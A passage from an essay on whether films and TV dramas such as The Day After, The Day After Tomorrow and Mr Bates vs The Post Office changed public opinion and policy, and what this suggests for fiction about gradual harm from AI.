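Vicsek and Pinter want more detailed visions of good futures, whereas Chubb and colleagues worry more about the lack of realistic stories. The argument for hopeful visions is that without them, people can say what they want to prevent but can't debate what they want instead. A few students asked for hopeful stories, and one feared that without them people would just keep adapting to whatever technology came next.

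The British focus groups give some reason to doubt that hopeful stories would be enough, because optimistic science fiction had given their members appealing gadgets but little idea of how a better society would work. They knew plenty of these stories, and they found science fiction's hopes more realistic than its fears, partly because the flip phones in *Star Trek* had come true. But the futures they described were mostly about medical cures and easier travel, much like the Budapest students' dishwashing robots, and they were especially pleased at the thought of never having to park.

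More optimism could also make gradual harm harder to see, at least for people like the Americans who already trusted surveillance. Vicsek and Pinter recognise a related danger, that technology companies could use attractive visions to whitewash their plans. A realistic warning seems more urgent than more optimism for a public that tends to find the hopes believable and the fears silly.

Backcasting, the method they recommend, could serve both purposes. A group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Suppose the group wants a benefits office in which anyone wrongly refused gets their money within a month. The appeal panel would need to read the original application instead of the software's summary, so the office would have to keep staff who can assess a claim by hand, and somebody would have to pay for their training. A scriptwriter could start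 from the same list and have the office drop the items one by one in successive budgets.

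## Past films and dramas whose public effects were studied

A television film can reach a large part of a country in one evening, whereas experiments and interviews usually involve a few hundred people. Researchers have sometimes questioned people before and after a film's release, most thoroughly for films about nuclear war and climate change. The closest precedent for a gradual route to harm is a British drama about faulty accounting software, though the evidence of its effects comes mainly from what politicians and companies did after it aired.

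### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war. In *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, Overpeck (2012) describes how its makers set it among farmers, doctors and airmen around Kansas City instead of in the president's bunker. A family is planning a wedding when the war begins. Many survivors of the explosions fall ill from radiation, and farmers scoff at official advice to scrape the contaminated topsoil off their fields. No character takes a political position on nuclear weapons.

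*Facing nuclear reality* (2018), by Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), credits the film with a major role in shaping American opinion on nuclear weapons. PSR is not a neutral judge, because it campaigned against the weapons and its members appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast.

Surveys from the time don't support the film's reputation. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Views of nuclear war and defence were much the same in both groups. But President Reagan gained support, even though the film seemed to criticise his arms build-up. This may be partly because his secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on the same channel straight after the film and said that preventing such a war was already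 American policy.

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the film and cited 14 that found no effect on what people wanted the government to do about nuclear weapons. Some surveyed a single class of students and others a national sample, at intervals from minutes to months after the broadcast. One reason for the lack of effect may be that 77% of Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union agreed to one too, so few were left to persuade.

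The film made people think about nuclear war more, which Fiske calls an increase in salience. This is a looser idea than ranking nuclear war high among the country's problems. The effect wore off after several weeks. People also came to expect less food, less medical care and fewer survivors after a nuclear war. Some telephoned anti-nuclear groups, mostly for information.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They argue that polls about government policy understated the film's influence. Respondents became less hopeful of surviving a nuclear war and less keen to survive one. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent nuclear war, yet they were more likely to say they would act against nuclear weapons, especially if they had watched the film. The loss of faith is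 the less certain result, because Fiske found essentially no such change across the wider research.

Many of these changes also occurred among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak think the heavy publicity was partly responsible. Campaigners had organised viewing parties, and conservatives had denounced the film for weeks. Researchers who only compared viewers with non-viewers would have missed much of the effect, because the argument about the film had reached both groups.

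A comparison over time has the opposite problem, because other events were happening at the same time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to place new missiles in West Germany. Powell's master's thesis on the period cites surveys in which the expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film came out. Comparing 1982 with 1984 might therefore suggest that the film had reassured people.

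People's existing beliefs also affected how they responded to the film. Overpeck describes two families on opposite sides of the nuclear debate who discussed it on a news programme. Both thought it argued against relying on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. One family called it propaganda, the other hoped it would wake people up, and neither changed its mind.

Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless say the film succeeded in changing both opinion and policy. They attribute this to pictures of Hiroshima and memories of other cities bombed in the Second World War.

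The surveys show little sign of the change in policy opinion that memories of the war are supposed to explain. Those memories don't explain the changes that did occur particularly well either, since young people, who had none, were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from the film. Memory may still have made the destruction easier to believe. If so, a gradual AI story has an advantage over a takeover plot, because many people have argued with an office over a computer error.

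Public opinion about AI today resembles opinion about nuclear weapons in 1983 in one respect. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank the issue below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. A film that only drew attention to AI could therefore matter without changing anyone's opinion, if politicians acted within a few weeks or something else kept people interested.

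### Reagan's diary

A film might also influence policy through one important viewer. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's viewing of the film, led to a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983).

In the rest of the entry, Reagan wrote that he couldn't say whether the film would help the anti-nuclear movement, but that his own reaction was that the United States had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. Five weeks later, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. He planned to have Shultz present it as a reason to continue existing policy, and Shultz more or less did.

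That second entry also records other influences on him. Reagan had come to think the Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that somebody should reassure them, and he had just attended a "most sobering" briefing on the plans for nuclear war. According to Overpeck, the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. He still wanted the new missiles in Europe, and he ordered faster research on defences against Soviet ones.

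The film may have contributed to Reagan's later willingness to negotiate. But accounts of its influence usually leave out the rest of that first diary entry, which shows that the film upset him and confirmed what he already believed. A politician who says a film about AI was frightening may likewise take it as a reason to build AI faster than a rival country.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a useful case because it turns a gradual harm into a sudden one. In the film, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current, and soon afterwards a giant wave floods Manhattan and a new ice age begins. Scientists at the time could not rule out that the current would stop, but the film invented the rapid freeze. Researchers in at least three countries studied how audiences reacted.

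In *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed 301 people at a Norwich cinema just before and just after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale (about 0.2 SD). But people's average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale (about 0.13 SD).

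The results are compatible, because people can think a danger is less likely and still worry about it more if they have just seen how bad it could be. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film isn't about either, so the audience may have come out worried about the environment in general.

A larger German study, *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), found a similar loss of certainty in matched questionnaires from 1,118 cinemagoers in six cities. Before the film, 42% thought a change in the global climate was very probable, and afterwards only 26% did. Most of those who changed their answer moved only to "rather probable", and the share who thought it improbable rose from 9% to 11%.

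Reusswig and colleagues had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable. They suggest that viewers thought of climate change as slow warming, saw an ice age instead, and wondered whether it was as certain as they had thought. They call this explanation highly speculative, but it fits what Busselle and Bilandzic say about realism, because viewers could compare the film with what they already knew, and it didn't match. Some of the British viewers also complained a month later that they couldn't tell which parts were science and which were Hollywood.

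The American evidence on *The Day After Tomorrow* is more favourable to the film. In a national survey, Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen it were more worried about global warming than those who hadn't, more inclined to act on it, and more likely to expect several of its effects on the United States. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film. The British and German researchers avoided that problem by questioning the same people twice. Neither study had a comparison group who saw something else, though, so some answers might have changed simply because people were asked the same questions again a few hours later.

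In the British research, Lowe and colleagues asked viewers what had caused the sudden change of climate in the film and let them choose more than one answer. Some 83% chose the immediate trigger, fresh water flowing into the Atlantic, but only 30% chose greenhouse gases, the long process behind it. If a film about AI ended with a spectacular collapse, its audience might likewise remember the power cut and forget the twenty years of purchasing decisions that had caused it.

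The film's disaster didn't make most viewers give up. Only 4% of the British viewers said there was no point in doing anything, while 44% said they would try to do more. In Germany, 82% thought the film's main message was to save the climate, and about 10% thought it was that nobody could do anything. When Lowe and colleagues brought 11 of the British viewers together a month later, several said that daily life had soon distracted them from the film, though at least one was recycling more.

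The film also attracted people who weren't looking to learn about climate change. Only 5% of the Norwich audience had come because they were interested in films about climate or the environment, while 74% had liked the trailer. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Climate change à la Hollywood* credits the publicity with a "mini boom" in attention to climate change, including among people who normally took little interest. A quieter film about gradual warming might have been more convincing but reached few people.

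British and German audiences had already learned from news reports that climate change meant slow warming before they saw the film. But many people, like the students in Budapest, get their picture of AI going wrong from films, so a new takeover film contradicts less of what they already believe. A takeover film might cause more doubt among people who already know about benefits software wrongly refusing claims, but nobody has tested this.

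### *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*

*Mr Bates vs The Post Office* portrays real harm that did not involve AI. From 1999, the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, the sub-postmasters' contracts made them responsible for it. Some used their savings to pay. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next morning, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

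The checks failed one after another. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble, so people with the same problem didn't find each other. The Post Office investigated the shortfalls and also brought many of the prosecutions. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, which was very hard for a shopkeeper who had only a printout. The Conversation's *Post Office scandal* reports that the Post Office wrongly accused thousands of people. Hundreds were convicted, and many more lost their businesses or homes.

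This comes close to satisfying all five questions. An organisation bought ordinary software for an ordinary reason, and the harm built up branch by branch as investigators, lawyers and judges each relied on the same figures. The appeal panel in the invented benefits office makes the same mistake. The question about motives is the doubtful one, because the Post Office kept defending Horizon long after its chief executive, Paula Vennells, had received complaints and evidence against it, and that stubbornness gave the drama its villains.

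ITV showed the four episodes in the first week of January 2024. They averaged 9.8 million viewers, more than any other new drama on the channel in over a decade (Euronews, 2024). A petition for Vennells to lose her CBE, a national honour, reportedly had 4,000 signatures before the broadcast (White, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*). It later passed a million, and she gave the honour back. Within a week of the last episode, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear the victims, and Parliament passed one that May. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, admitted for the first time that it should contribute to compensation (The Conversation, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office is perfect social realism*).

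After the broadcast, 50 new potential victims also contacted lawyers, according to ITV's *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a web page for advertisers. ITV had a commercial reason to promote the power of television. But Richard Moorhead, a law professor who sat on the board advising the government on compensation, was surprised too. In Exeter Law School's *Professor Richard Moorhead reflects on the impact of Mr Bates* (2024), he says he had expected the drama to have an impact, but nothing like the public reaction that followed.

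The scandal was already public when the drama aired. *Computer Weekly* had reported on it in 2009. Alan Bates and more than 500 other sub-postmasters had taken the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in 2019 that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In 2021, the Court of Appeal began overturning large numbers of convictions. A public inquiry was also under way, though The Conversation notes that it had received little attention. Most of those convicted were still waiting to clear their names at the time of the broadcast.

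The earlier work makes it hard to say how much the drama achieved by itself. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same people before and after it, as researchers did in 1983. But the timing is strong evidence that it sped things up, since ministers did within days of the broadcast what they hadn't done in the four years since the High Court ruling. They could act that quickly only because judges had already established that the software was unreliable. If ITV had shown the same drama in 2008, the Post Office could have answered that the courts had found these people guilty.

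In *Mr Bates vs the Post Office and the power of storytelling*, Owen also points out that 2024 was an election year and asks what it means for democracy when a television drama can hurry a government into bypassing the normal judicial process. The drama was right about the victims, but a persuasive drama about guilty people could create the same pressure.

Other British dramas have a reputation for changing policy. The Conversation's *Mr Bates vs the Post Office* mentions Ken Loach's *Cathy Come Home* (1966), about homelessness, and Jimmy McGovern's *Hillsborough* (1996), about a disaster at a football ground. The article also says that, despite ample news coverage of the Post Office scandal, viewers needed the drama to grasp what the errors had done to people. That may be true, but a list of successes doesn't show how often such dramas work, because broadcasters have presumably shown many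 others about injustices that nobody put right.

Nearly ten million people a night watched *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about accounting software. This is encouraging for fiction about AI because it shows that a gradual story can hold an audience if the people in it have enough to lose. But viewers knew that the events were real and that the victims were alive and asking for specific things, one of which Parliament could grant by passing a law to overturn their convictions. A story set in 2035 would have no existing injustice for viewers to help correct.

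The drama also came about 24 years after the first branches got Horizon, too late to prevent the harm. The new law cleared people's names but did not change how courts treat evidence from computers. The Post Office story may therefore tell us more about how a drama could help people already harmed by an automated system than about whether fiction can stop such a system from spreading.

### Killer robots and rules for AI

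In AI policy, researchers have looked most closely at the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter studied the campaigners in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), before the experiment she ran with Kevin Young. She interviewed leading figures and took part in important events, because scholars often said that popular culture affects world politics but rarely checked whether it did.

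People understand the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" at once because of films, but it also makes it easy for opponents to say that the campaigners have watched too much television. The campaign didn't avoid the comparison with fiction. In 2014, its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published one article called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and another whose title warned that science fiction might become reality.

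Carpenter was interested in the idea that stories help to define a problem. On this view, *The Terminator* could affect what diplomats imagine when somebody says "autonomous weapon", even if it never persuaded any of them to vote for a ban. They might think of a walking robot that hates people and overlook a missile that chooses its own target. Interviews and observation are good ways to study this because they show which comparisons people make and avoid. They are much less useful for judging whether a ban would have had more support without the films. In Young and Carpenter's later experiment, a reminder of science fiction made no significant difference overall, which suggests that the comparison may neither help nor hurt campaigners much with the general public.

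Some American legal scholars give fiction a much larger role. They argue that decades of films about computers that rebel and kill have led people to see AI negatively, and that governments should allow for this distortion before they regulate. The proposals they discuss include pauses in the development of advanced AI, legal moratoria, and a federal agency to license the most capable systems. They warn that a pause could be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer the status quo, and that licensing could stifle innovation and make companies less competitive.

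The surveys provide little evidence that science fiction makes people afraid of AI, so the first half of this argument needs stronger support. Many people who want strict rules also have reasons that don't come from films, such as their jobs or their children's use of chatbots.

The second half doesn't depend on films. If licensing would stifle innovation, that is a reason against it, and if it would prevent a disaster, that is a reason for it, whether or not some of its supporters got the idea from a film like *The Terminator*.

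Fiction could also bias policy towards too little regulation. A minister who expects danger to look like a robot army may see no need for rules about software that sorts benefit claims. The preference for existing arrangements might keep a pause in force for too long, but it also helps keep a faulty system running once an office depends on it.
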